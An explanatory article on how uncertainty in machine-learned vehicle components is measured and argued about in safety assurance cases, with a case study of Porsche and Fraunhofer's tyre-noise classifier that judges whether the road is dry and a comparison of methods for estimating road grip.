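# Reducing machine-learning uncertainty in vehicle control and its effect on safety assurance

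## What uncertainty and assurance mean for a learned vehicle controller

A vehicle controller is the hardware and software that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and drive commands. In many recent vehicles, part of that software is learned, meaning that engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it by hand. Learned components estimate road grip, predict how the car will respond to a steering command, find pedestrians in camera images and, in some systems, steer. They handle tasks for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules. Without such rules, there is also no complete specification to test against, so some uncertainty about the component's behaviour remains after design, training and testing. Before the car goes on the road, someone has to argue that it is safe enough despite this residual uncertainty.

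### From the sensor to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical automated-driving system as a chain of modules. Perception uses sensor data to detect objects and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning generates a trajectory for the car, and a control layer converts that trajectory into commands for the actuators, the devices that operate the steering, throttle and brakes.

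Learned components can sit at any of these stages. In perception they are almost unavoidable, because no one can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (Burton, 2023) gives examples of differing complexity: linear regression for "virtual sensors" (software estimates that stand in for a physical sensor), support vector machines for trajectory prediction, and deep neural networks for predicting pedestrians. A small classifier that infers from tyre noise whether the road is dry is near the simple end of that range.

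An end-to-end system maps raw sensor input directly to control commands. It has fewer parts, but as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) points out, engineers can trace a failure to its source far more easily in a modular system. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a design between the two, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle. A learned decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

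Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI-based layer that tests every proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic law. Because the layer is AI-based, it needs its own safety argument. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a more conservative arrangement, in which classical algorithms serve as safety layers and fallbacks for a learned policy.

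Because of such checks, a wrong output does not necessarily cause an accident. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how one can lead to the other. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture leave a weakness in the model. A triggering condition in the surroundings, such as low sun, exposes the weakness, and the model produces an error. The error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not catch or compensate for it, so that the system can take an unsafe action. A quoted failure rate means little unless the reader knows which of these steps was counted.

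### Noise and ignorance

Engineers commonly divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the world and the sensors. For example, pedestrians standing at the kerb facing the road step out in some recordings and stay put in others. More recordings will not remove this uncertainty, because the same picture fits both outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A detector trained only on images of dry streets may do badly in snow, and adding images of snowy streets should help.

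The division depends on the model as much as on the world. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate this with an imaginary universe of two planets. Newton's laws give the position of each planet exactly. A model built only from the frequency of past sightings gives probabilities, so within that model the positions are a matter of chance. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For the pedestrian at the kerb, a camera sharp enough to show which way the person is looking might separate scenes that used to be indistinguishable.

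Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, add ontological uncertainty, which arises when a model completely omits something relevant. Their example is a third planet missing from the model. On the road, it might be a kind of vehicle for which the designers had no category. They argue that redundant sensors and similar measures inside the car can hardly cope with this uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know about. They consider observation in the field after release a better way to address it.

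Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers use these two terms for half a dozen quantities. One popular method takes a model with many plausible parameter settings and treats the entropy (a measure of spread) of its averaged prediction as the total uncertainty. It labels the average entropy of the separate predictions aleatoric and the difference between the two epistemic. The paper shows that, with finite data, this difference only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. An "epistemic uncertainty" readout in a car therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate measure of what the model has yet to learn.

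Their alternative defines uncertainty as the loss one expects even after choosing the best available action. Suppose a car must decide whether to brake, where braking needlessly means a loss of 1 unit and hitting someone a loss of 1,000. If the probability that a pedestrian is in the way is 2%, the expected loss is 20 from driving on and 0.98 from braking, so the car should brake. It should also brake at a probability of 50%, where the expected loss from braking is only 0.5. The 2% case is therefore more uncertain by this measure, but entropy ranks the 50% case higher, at 1 bit compared with 0.14. Which case counts as more uncertain depends on what the measure is used for, and a safety argument needs the one that accounts for consequences.

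### The assurance case

Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a claim holds. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) stresses that the argument must refer to a defined application in a defined environment. Researchers have applied such methods to learned driving functions for some years. The examples listed in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) include the trajectory predictor of Baidu's open-source Apollo system and SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians.

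Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the argument as a diagram, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to its sub-claims. Circles refer to evidence. Context boxes fix the meaning and scope of a claim, and an oval marked "A" holds an assumption that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Solid arrowheads show support, and hollow ones show context.

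For an emergency brake, the top rectangle might claim that the function is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 50 km/h. A context box would define those streets and their weather, which together with the speed limit make up the operating domain. The strategy might be to argue over each known hazard, with one sub-claim for missed pedestrians and another for braking when nothing is in the way. A circle under the sub-claim on missed pedestrians would refer to test results. A critic can add a dashed arrow from counter-evidence to any box or line, and a cross over whatever the counter-evidence defeats. SCSC states that the notation only documents what somebody asserts, so drawing an argument this way does not make it true.

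The hazards that such a case has to cover fall under two standards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and systematic errors in hardware or software. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification or performance of a function falls short. If a pedestrian detector runs exactly as built but misses a person in low sun, that failure falls under ISO 21448, as do most of the failures peculiar to learned components.

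### A contract that no test can fully check

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, supply a framework for reasoning about these shortfalls. It begins with a safety contract, which in symbols reads:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M is the learned model, A is the set of assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the vehicle, and G is the set of guarantees that the output must meet whenever the input satisfies A. One example of a requirement is to locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres.

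No realistic model meets such a contract for every input, so Burton and Herd relax it. They ask how probable it is that the guarantee holds, given that the assumptions do, and they weight each input by how often it occurs on the road:

(summed probability of inputs that satisfy both A and G) ÷ (summed probability of inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable probability of meeting the guarantee. If AC is 0.999, the component may fail on at most one input in a thousand, with inputs weighted by how often they occur on the road.

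The weighting can determine whether a detector passes. Suppose a detector fails on one input in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 50 in heavy rain. If a tenth of its driving takes place in heavy rain, its failure rate is about 0.0021, about twice what the criterion allows. On a test dataset in which only one image in a hundred shows heavy rain, its measured failure rate would be about 0.0003, and it would pass comfortably.

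Engineers can measure only that kind of rate. They count the failures among the samples that satisfy the assumptions and divide by the number of those samples. As Burton notes, this treats every input as equally likely, so the samples have to mirror the distribution expected in the operating domain, which nobody can describe perfectly for open traffic. Testers also often cannot observe directly whether the guarantee holds, so they measure properties such as recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds) and infer from these that it does. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate that occurs in operation the assurance gap, and not knowing its size is a form of assurance uncertainty.

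### What a run without failures shows

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with the same unknown probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the tester can put the rate below 0.003 with 95% confidence. For 100,000 clean trials, the same calculation gives 0.00003. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. Drug regulators also use this "rule of three", as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial had.

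These are upper bounds, and the true failure rate may be far lower. At a rate of 0.003, a component that makes one decision a second would fail every five and a half minutes on average. At 0.00003, it would fail about every nine hours. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the upper bound to roughly 0.0047. The 95% figure describes the test procedure, not the probability that the component is safe, which also depends on how confident one was before testing.

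These ceilings depend on the two assumptions at the start. If heavy rain makes up 5% of driving but all the trials take place on dry roads, the trials provide evidence only about dry roads. If the component fails on one rainy input in ten, its overall failure rate is at least 0.005, above the ceiling from 1,000 trials. If it fails on one in fifty, the rate is at least 0.001, more than thirty times the ceiling from 100,000 trials.

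The independence assumption fails just as easily. If 100,000 video frames show 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at 100 frames each, neighbouring frames are nearly copies of one another and shouldn't count as separate trials. Treating each encounter as one trial is safer, and it brings the ceiling on the failure probability back to 0.003, now per encounter. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also raises the possibility that developers have already tuned the system to pass a zero-failure test, in which case a pass partly reflects the tuning.

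*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) handles uneven conditions by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with strong wind, and keeping a separate account of the evidence for each. It then combines the accounts according to how often each situation occurs. Applying the same division to the zero-failure calculation shows how little evidence there can be for one situation. If only 50 of the 1,000 failure-free trials took place in rain, the ceiling on the failure rate in rain is about 0.06. The method still assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, and somebody has to choose the situations.

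### Four levels of not knowing

Burton and Herd sort these different kinds of problems using a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. The right-hand column shows how it applies to the test of 1,000 clean trials.

| Level | What is uncertain | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome itself, because reality is random; variance measures it | Whether the next input will cause a failure, even if the failure rate is known |
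| 2 | The probability; confidence intervals express it | Whether the failure rate is 0.003, zero or something in between |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence behind that probability | Whether the trials contain enough rain |
| 4 | The structure of the system and its surroundings | Whether some condition that nobody listed matters as much as rain |

Statistics works well on the first two levels, and subjective probabilities may help on the third. On the fourth, people can at best rank their knowledge as better or worse. Burton and Herd also rate the uncertainty on each level by severity, from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. "Mild" means there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a correct probability. By their definition, an argument deserves high confidence when its assertions carry only mild uncertainty on all four levels. Even a test report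 with a narrow confidence interval can fully meet this standard on levels 1 and 2 without addressing levels 3 and 4.

Burton and Herd look for weaknesses in an argument using three kinds of assertion that Richard Hawkins and colleagues distinguished in 2011. Their running example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an author can mark an assertion with a small black square to show that a separate argument addresses confidence in it.

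Asserted context is the claim that the definitions and assumptions fit. This claim is hard to support for pedestrian detection because no one has a complete definition of a pedestrian. A detector might pass every test and still miss a person in a carnival costume because neither the requirements nor the data covered this case. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, human or not. More restrictive assumptions about the environment also help.

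Asserted evidence is the claim that the evidence is trustworthy and sufficient for what it supports. For example, testers need inputs unlike the training data to measure how well a vehicle's out-of-distribution detector flags them, but such inputs are rare on the road and hard to define. If testers use synthetic images, someone must argue that these resemble the real ones. Evidence also becomes outdated as roads and traffic change, which is why *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) treats confidence in an argument's validity as something to revise during operation.

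Asserted inference is the claim that the sub-claims, if true, establish the conclusion. For example, an excellent out-of-distribution detector contributes little to safety if most dangerous errors occur on ordinary inputs. With an opaque network, it is difficult to tell which inputs cause the errors, so the inference can be weak even when the context and evidence are sound. It is perhaps the easiest part of the argument to overlook, because a paper on a new uncertainty method can report excellent measurements without addressing it.

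Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing assurance argument may be possible where the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or where the model is opaque but the task is simple and well defined. They regard such an argument as inconceivable with the methods of 2023 if environment, task and system are all highly uncertain. They propose restricting the conditions of use at first, then relaxing the restrictions as evidence from operation accumulates, including accident rates. Waymo now has such evidence from more than 200 million driverless miles, a scale that did not exist when they wrote.

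### Three ways to reduce uncertainty

When engineers report that they have "reduced the uncertainty" of a learned component, they may have made any of three quite separate gains.

Better training data or a better design might reduce the component's failure rate from one in 500 to one in 1,000, which would benefit everyone on the road even if nobody measured it. But the retrained model is a new model, so tests of the old version no longer count in full, and the case for the car's safety may be weaker for a while even if the car is safer. Improving one property can also worsen another, so Burton and Herd want evidence that an update does not degrade other properties unacceptably.

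More testing can also reduce uncertainty about the failure rate without changing how the car drives. Increasing the number of representative, failure-free trials from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers the upper bound on the failure rate a hundredfold. If the longer test instead finds 200 failures, the rate is about 0.002, known quite precisely, and the component no longer qualifies under an acceptance criterion that requires a success rate of 0.999.

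The remaining gain is that a component can signal when its output is unreliable. A runtime monitor can then slow the car, switch to a simpler controller or hand over to a driver. Gansch and Adee class this as uncertainty tolerance and consider it necessary because prevention and removal cannot reduce uncertainty enough in open traffic. The signal must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the detections given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Burton and Herd warn that neural networks' confidence scores often do not match how frequently their outputs are correct.

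The benefit of such a signal is easy to calculate, but proving it takes a lot of testing. If a component fails once in 1,000 inputs and the monitor catches nine in ten failures, the failure rate drops to one in 10,000 inputs, provided that the fallback works and false alarms cause no problems. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least nine in ten, testers must see it flag 29 independent failures without missing any. At one failure per 1,000 inputs, that takes about 29,000 trials on average, and a more reliable component needs more.

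## A tyre-noise classifier that tells the chassis whether the road is dry

Burton and Herd thought a convincing safety argument was possible in an uncertain environment, provided engineers understand the system well. An earlier project at Porsche and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich comes close to that situation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned component that uses microphones in the wheel housings to judge, in real time, whether the road is dry. Chassis and powertrain control use the result to adapt to the available grip, for instance by adjusting the suspension or the spoiler. "Dry" means that nothing lies between the tyre and the road surface, so wet and snowy roads both count as not dry.

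A layer of water makes tyre noise louder above 1 kHz, and *Detection of Water on Road Surface with Acoustic Vector Sensor* describes a method that uses this effect to detect water from the roadside. Porsche sells a related system for its cars called Wet Mode, described in its *High driving stability even in the rain*. Acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings detect spray, so the car can warn the driver and prepare its stability and traction control. Burton and colleagues do not say whether their classifier is part of Wet Mode.

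### Why only a false "dry" is dangerous

If the classifier outputs "not dry" on a dry road, the chassis uses unnecessarily cautious settings and the car loses some performance. If it outputs "dry" on a wet road, the chassis uses settings that assume more grip than the road provides. Only a false "dry" can violate a safety goal, because the cautious settings are safe on any surface.

This asymmetry depends on the vehicle function that uses the classifier, and the same classifier would not have it in a different function. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, note that present emergency braking systems calculate the time to a collision as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms. If such a system braked earlier on slippery roads, a false "slippery" could make it brake for no reason, and neither answer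 would be a safe default.

Earlier versions of the tyre-noise classifier could influence the chassis only within limits built into the vehicle function. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it. The lowest rating is "quality management" (QM), for which an ordinary development process is enough. The four higher ratings are Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding. With the limits in place, the classifier needed only QM.

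The project then examined the effect of loosening the limits to get more benefit from the classifier. A wrong "dry" could then change the car's behaviour much more, so the classifier received a new requirement, rated ASIL B, not to output "dry" on a road that is not dry. The evidence had to be stronger because the car depended more on the classifier, even though the classifier erred no more often.

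### From a sound to a decision

The algorithm is Adaptive Generalised Learning Vector Quantisation (AGLVQ). It belongs to a family of methods that represent each class by typical examples, called prototypes, and classify a new input by its distance from them.

Training starts with features, numbers that summarise a stretch of sound. The algorithm then places prototypes for "dry" and "not dry" so that they lie far apart. In the basic method, GLVQ, training tries to reduce the following quantity over all the samples, as Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, set out:

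μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) ÷ (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the squared distance from a sample to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The value is −1 if the sample coincides with a correct prototype and 1 if it coincides with a wrong one.

AGLVQ adds a threshold that sets a boundary around the dry prototype and a fitted polynomial that moves the prototype according to the driving context. Burton and colleagues do not list the context inputs, but speed is an obvious candidate. Tyre noise rises by about 6 decibels with each doubling of speed, according to *Embedded Acoustic Intelligence for Automotive Systems* (2025), so a prototype that fits a dry road at 50 km/h would fit poorly at 100 km/h.

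While the car is moving, the system extracts the same features from the current sound, adapts the dry prototype and measures the distance between the two. It outputs "dry" only if

‖x − w(c)‖ ≤ θ

where x is the current sample, w(c) is the dry prototype adapted to context c, and θ is the threshold. Any other sound counts as not dry.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the threshold. Suppose the classifier uses two features, loudness above 1 kHz and loudness below it, in arbitrary units. The dry prototype is at (2, 5), the other prototype is at (8, 5), and the threshold is 2.

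| Sample | Distance to dry prototype | Distance to other prototype | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | 1.4 | 5.1 | Dry |
| (4.5, 5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | Not dry |
| (2, 12) | 7.0 | 9.2 | Not dry |

All three samples lie nearer to the dry prototype, so a plain nearest-prototype rule would label them all dry. The threshold excludes the second, which is ambiguous, and the third, a loud rumble unlike either class. A smaller threshold would exclude more false "dry" results but would also miss more roads that are dry. The engineers used precision and recall for each class to choose the thresholds, and checked them on the available test data.

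### What the engineers did about the surroundings

The assurance case is an argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, that the classifier meets its technical requirements, especially the one on false "dry" results. Its supporting claims concern the engineers' understanding of the operating domain, the suitability of the learning technique, the coverage of the training data and the performance of the trained classifier. Further arguments cover robustness to changes in the surroundings and to differences between the test cars and customers' cars.

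The claim about the operating domain draws on a systematic search for triggering conditions. From their knowledge of acoustics and experience with the QM version, the engineers identified the tyres, the road surface and the medium through which the sound travels as the main influences on the sound. They broke each into physical properties, such as the rubber mixture, pressure and dimensions of the tyres. All feasible combinations of these properties made up a domain model, which the engineers could use to check for gaps in their safety requirements, training data and tests.

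Other research makes the list plausible. In their review of tyre-noise studies, *Data-driven artificial intelligence applications for tyre-road-noise prediction and road condition monitoring*, Demetgul and Lazarova-Molnar also name surface texture, tread pattern and speed, and say that recent studies stress the influence of temperature. But experts who agree on the main influences may still have missed others that matter.

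Even this relatively simple task had too many combinations of properties to test. In an invented example, eight properties with five possible values each give 390,625 combinations, but testing only the lowest and highest value of each property in turn takes 16 tests. Burton and colleagues reduced the number of tests in this way, using experts' judgement of which properties mattered and which might depend on each other. For tyre dimensions, they tested only the smallest and largest sizes because they could find no interaction with other properties.

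The smaller set of tests supports the claims about data coverage and performance only if that judgement is right. The classifier could also pass with the narrowest and widest tyres but fail with one in between, a possibility Burton and colleagues do not discuss. In the invented example above, suppose that a wet road gives a sample at (3.5, 3) with the narrowest tyre and (3.5, 7) with the widest. Both samples are 2.5 from the dry prototype, so the classifier correctly outputs "not dry". A medium tyre's sample halfway between them, at (3.5, 5), would be only 1.5 away, and the classifier would wrongly output "dry". Real tyre noise may never behave like this, but ruling it out takes knowledge of the acoustics or a test with a medium tyre.

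Field tests on tracks and public roads helped to correct such mistakes. When the domain model could not explain the classifier's behaviour, the engineers refined the model and added specific problem cases to the tests they repeated for later versions. They also compared field data with the operating conditions they had assumed. This work supports the claims about both the operating domain and performance. A long series of drives without new anomalies would suggest that the domain model is nearly complete, but the project had no quantitative rule for how long the series should be.

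The engineers simulated some conditions that are hard to arrange on a road. They added noise to recorded and synthetic signals to test the robustness claim directly. They also checked that the pre-processing did not give wet and dry sounds similar features, because no classifier could then tell them apart.

### Choosing a model that people can inspect

Choosing AGLVQ was one way to reduce uncertainty. The dry prototype has the same form as the features of a recording, so acoustics experts could judge whether it resembled a dry road. They could also study the polynomial and the region around the prototype in which the classifier outputs "dry". This analysis revealed potential error patterns without relying on testing to find them by chance. In the assurance case, the analysis supports the claim that the learning technique suits the task.

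The other advantage is continuity. If noise shifts a sample by 0.1 in the feature space, its distance from a fixed prototype changes by at most 0.1. In the invented example, a wet-road sample at a distance of 2.5 can become a false "dry" only if something shifts it by at least 0.5. Neural networks generally have no such simple limit. Burton and colleagues used this property to study the influence of factors such as tread depth, and it let them analyse coverage over fewer dimensions and run significantly fewer field tests.

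That adds to what is known about the classifier without making it more accurate. Saralajew and colleagues tested related models on images of handwritten digits, using small changes designed to cause errors. Under the worst changes of one type, GLVQ with a single prototype per class was 49% accurate and an ordinary neural network was 50% accurate. On unaltered images, the network was far more accurate, at 99% compared with 83%. With 128 prototypes per class, GLVQ reached 95% on unaltered images and 68% on altered ones. Road noise is not designed to cause errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the tyre-noise classifier fails. They do suggest that representing dry roads with a single prototype may oversimplify them and reduce accuracy.

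The continuity argument also covers only the part of the system after feature extraction. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies prototype classifiers that get their features from a deep network. If the network can stretch small differences by a factor of up to L, a safety margin of ε between features guarantees a margin of only ε/L in the original input. With L = 100, a margin of 0.5 shrinks to 0.005. The paper's training method reduces this stretching but enforces the limit only at sampled points, so the robustness results are measurements rather than guarantees. If Porsche replaced its engineered features with a deep network, much of this part of the assurance case would need new evidence.

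### Four microphones and one road

The system combines samples from several microphones and time steps before it outputs "dry". If the predictions conflict, it chooses "not dry". This supports the claim that the technical safety requirements are sufficient, because each individual classification need not be as reliable. How much it helps depends on whether the errors have common causes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of four microphones produces a false "dry" on 1% of wet stretches, and that the car accepts "dry" only if all four agree. If the errors are independent, all four are wrong with a probability of 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. But suppose a tenth of each microphone's errors come from a cause that affects all four at once. That cause alone produces a false "dry" on 0.1% of wet stretches, or 1 in 1,000. The remaining errors, if independent, coincide on only about 7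 in a billion. Using eight microphones would still leave the overall rate at about 1 in 1,000.

Many things could cause errors at a car's microphones to occur together. The tyres are usually of the same make and roll over the same asphalt. If all the microphones rely on the same dry prototype, a mistake in that prototype affects them all. Samples from successive moments, like neighbouring video frames, have even more in common.

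Testing can reveal a shared error rate of 1 in 1,000, but it cannot realistically confirm a rate of 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, about 3,000 independent wet stretches without a false "dry" would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A limit of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million stretches. Anyone who quotes the lower rate is therefore assuming that the microphones' errors are independent, and testing one microphone at a time provides no evidence for that. It would be more useful to record how often several microphones are wrong together.

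Requiring all four microphones to agree also makes the chassis use its cautious settings more often on dry roads. If each microphone wrongly outputs "not dry" 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, at least one of the four will do so about 19% of the time. This is acceptable here only because the cautious settings are safe.

Sensors that work on different principles should share fewer errors. In a project completed in 2024, the Graz University of Technology, Infineon and AVL combined a time-of-flight camera, which can detect the depth of water on the road, with estimates of grip from the car's motion. AustriaTech's *SenseRoad_AD* reports that the combination outperformed each method alone in every scenario tested. However, the camera was less resistant to vibration than intended and had a shorter range than expected. Microphones in a wheel housing may avoid these hardware problems.

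### The weaknesses that remained

Burton and colleagues included AGLVQ's known weaknesses in the assurance case, along with evidence on how well the countermeasures worked. The most basic weakness was poor generalisation. With a single prototype for all dry roads, a tight threshold rejects many dry surfaces, and a loose one accepts sounds from wet surfaces. The context polynomial eased this trade-off somewhat but could not handle completely new kinds of road surface.

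In certain situations, the polynomial also moved the dry prototype slightly towards the region of not-dry sounds. In the invented example, moving the prototype from (2, 5) to (3, 5) brings the ambiguous sample at (4.5, 5) within 1.5 of the prototype, so the output changes from "not dry" to "dry". If the road is damp, the adaptation has caused the error that the ASIL B requirement forbids.

The third weakness is that the distance, the only available indication of how certain the classification was, ignores the relationship between features. The samples (3, 6) and (3, 4) are equally far from the dry prototype at (2, 5). But if both features tend to rise and fall together on dry roads, the second sample is much less typical. Learning a distance that accounts for such relationships could help. However, in the digit experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, the model that learned such a distance,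 with one prototype per class, kept an accuracy of only 3% under the changes that left plain GLVQ with 49%. This remedy could therefore remove the robustness for which the engineers had chosen the classifier.

A distance also does not translate directly into a probability of error. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, 2015) examines when a prototype classifier should decline to answer. It separates ambiguous inputs, which lie near the boundary between classes, from outliers, which resemble nothing in the training data. A common score, the ratio μ that GLVQ uses in training, can fail to distinguish them. If the invented samples are treated as dry, μ is −0.32 for the ambiguous sound at (4.5, 5) and −0.27 for the strange rumble at (2, 12). Fischer and colleagues also found that separate thresholds for different prototypes work better than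 one global threshold, especially with simple models, because the same distance can mean different things in different regions.

Burton and colleagues proposed adding uncertainty estimates and an out-of-distribution detector for use during driving. With a calibrated estimate, the car could loosen its settings only when the probability that the road is dry is at least, say, 99.9%. Out-of-distribution detection would support the argument that the system responds safely to sounds missing from the domain model. Both would strengthen the part of the assurance case that deals with the weaknesses of AGLVQ. But the project did not test either proposal, so in 2021 neither provided evidence for the assurance case.

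Such a detector would also miss some errors if it used the same features as the classifier. Suppose a wet road with an unusual porous surface muffles the high frequencies and produces a sample close to the dry prototype. The detector would then accept the sample as ordinary. A camera or a rain sensor might detect the water, but more analysis of the same sound would not.

### No agreed failure rate

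Burton and colleagues considered AGLVQ generally suitable for the task and the assurance case convincing. They do not publish a rate of false "dry" results, and they leave open what rate the classifier would have to demonstrate. The project set acceptance criteria, such as a certain accuracy for each class on all validation datasets, but left unsettled how these would relate to the rate of false "dry" results on the road and how much testing would be enough.

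The standards of the time offered little help in deciding how often the classifier could safely be wrong. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can judge software qualitatively, and an ASIL B rating governs how rigorously they develop it without setting a tolerable rate of misclassification. The forerunner of ISO 21448 called for quantitative targets but left developers to set them for each function. The project therefore relied mainly on qualitative arguments about robustness, backed by extensive field tests, and its authors recommended that a qualified outside party examine the safety argument. Outside review matters here because the people who built the system and its safety argument also wrote the published assessment.

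If Porsche had decided to tolerate one false "dry" per 10,000 wet stretches, the rule of three would have required about 30,000 independent stretches without an error, and more for each condition that needed its own evidence. *Safe AI Sensors*, Fraunhofer IKS's current description of its work on road-sensing microphones, includes a step of this kind, in which engineers divide the operating domain by the factors that affect performance, verify the component statistically and calculate how many test kilometres they need. The description gives no results for the tyre-noise classifier.

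### Can newer grip estimates judge their own reliability?

Learned estimates of road grip have become more varied since 2021, but few include an uncertainty figure usable in a safety argument. A 2026 review, *Predictive Tires for Electric and Autonomous Vehicles*, compares several learned and hybrid methods of predicting friction and finds only one with a statistically calibrated measure of uncertainty. Another method provides confidence intervals, but its developers have validated it only on wet and dry asphalt.

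The most informative test used cameras. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways to predict a lower bound for grip at each point of the road ahead, which the true grip should exceed 95% of the time. Like a false "dry", a bound that is too high makes the car rely on grip that the road does not offer. The researchers used 37 hours of driving data from Finland and kept the training and test locations at least 55 metres apart. They also tested the methods on three separate drives on other days and roads.

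Four of the methods are standard. An ensemble compares the predictions of five networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off. Gaussian regression trains a network to output a mean and a variance, and quantile regression trains it to output the bounds directly. The researchers' own method first estimates the probability of each surface state, such as dry, wet or icy. It then combines the typical grip distributions of those states:

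p(g) = Σ p(state) × q(g | state)

where p(g) is the predicted distribution of grip g, and q is the distribution measured for each state in the training data. The table gives the percentage of measurements above the predicted lower bound, for which the target is 95.

| Method | Ordinary test set | Snowfall in the dark | Snowy road in daylight | Wet and slushy road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 89.9 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 75.4 |
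| Monte Carlo dropout | 89.5 | 80.1 | 86.6 | 67.5 |
| Gaussian regression | 96.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 | 82.7 |
| Quantile regression | 93.4 | 84.8 | 93.6 | 72.4 |
| Surface-state method | 97.3 | 88.8 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

Quantile regression came close to the target on the ordinary test set, but on the wet and slushy drive, the road was more slippery than the predicted lower bound for 27.6% of the measurements. The nominal 95% therefore held only under conditions similar to those in the training data, and an assurance case would have to state this restriction as an assumption.

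The surface-state method held up best overall, although it too missed the target during snowfall. It did so well partly because its intervals were wide. On the ordinary test set, they averaged about 0.20 for grip, compared with 0.07 for quantile regression, on a scale where dry asphalt typically scores 0.82. The method's design also means that a small error in the network's probabilities can shift the bound sharply and have a large effect on the car's speed. If the network gives a 10% probability to snow and 90% to dry asphalt, the lowest 5% of the combined distribution falls within the range for snow, at a grip of perhaps 0.35. If the probability of snow drops to 4%, the bound moves up to the range for dry asphalt. The reference values came from an optical road sensor with an expected accuracy of about 0.1, so the test did not measure the grip of the car's own tyres.

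Hariharan and colleagues, from the tyre maker Goodyear and the University of Illinois, built classifiers that use only signals production cars already have, such as wheel speeds, torques and acceleration. The classifiers separate dry or damp roads from snow and ice during steady cruising. The researchers left out wet roads, partly because tyres behave similarly on wet and dry surfaces when there is little slip. Sound has an advantage on wet roads because a microphone can pick up spray even when the wheels barely slip.

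Their better classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, recognised 98% of the samples with good grip and 92% of the slippery ones, so it labelled 8% of the samples from snow and ice as "grip". The researchers also report that 92.5% of all "grip" results were correct, which is consistent with a test set containing equal numbers of both classes. If only 5% of the samples came from snow and ice, 99.6% of the same classifier's "grip" results would be correct, but it would still miss 8% of the slippery samples. A safety argument for a requirement like Porsche's needs the figure for slippery roads, because the share of correct "grip" results can be high in a mild climate simply because few roads are slippery.

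Even the 8% may be too optimistic. The classifier analyses four-second windows of driving that start a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows share 97.5% of their data. The researchers split individual windows randomly between training and testing, and acknowledge that information may have leaked between the two sets. They also tested the classifier on complete unseen drives, but did not calculate error rates for them. They suggest obtaining a confidence score by comparing the outputs of methods that use images, weather data and vehicle physics. As with the four microphones, agreement between these methods would be weak evidence that they are right when they share a cause of error.

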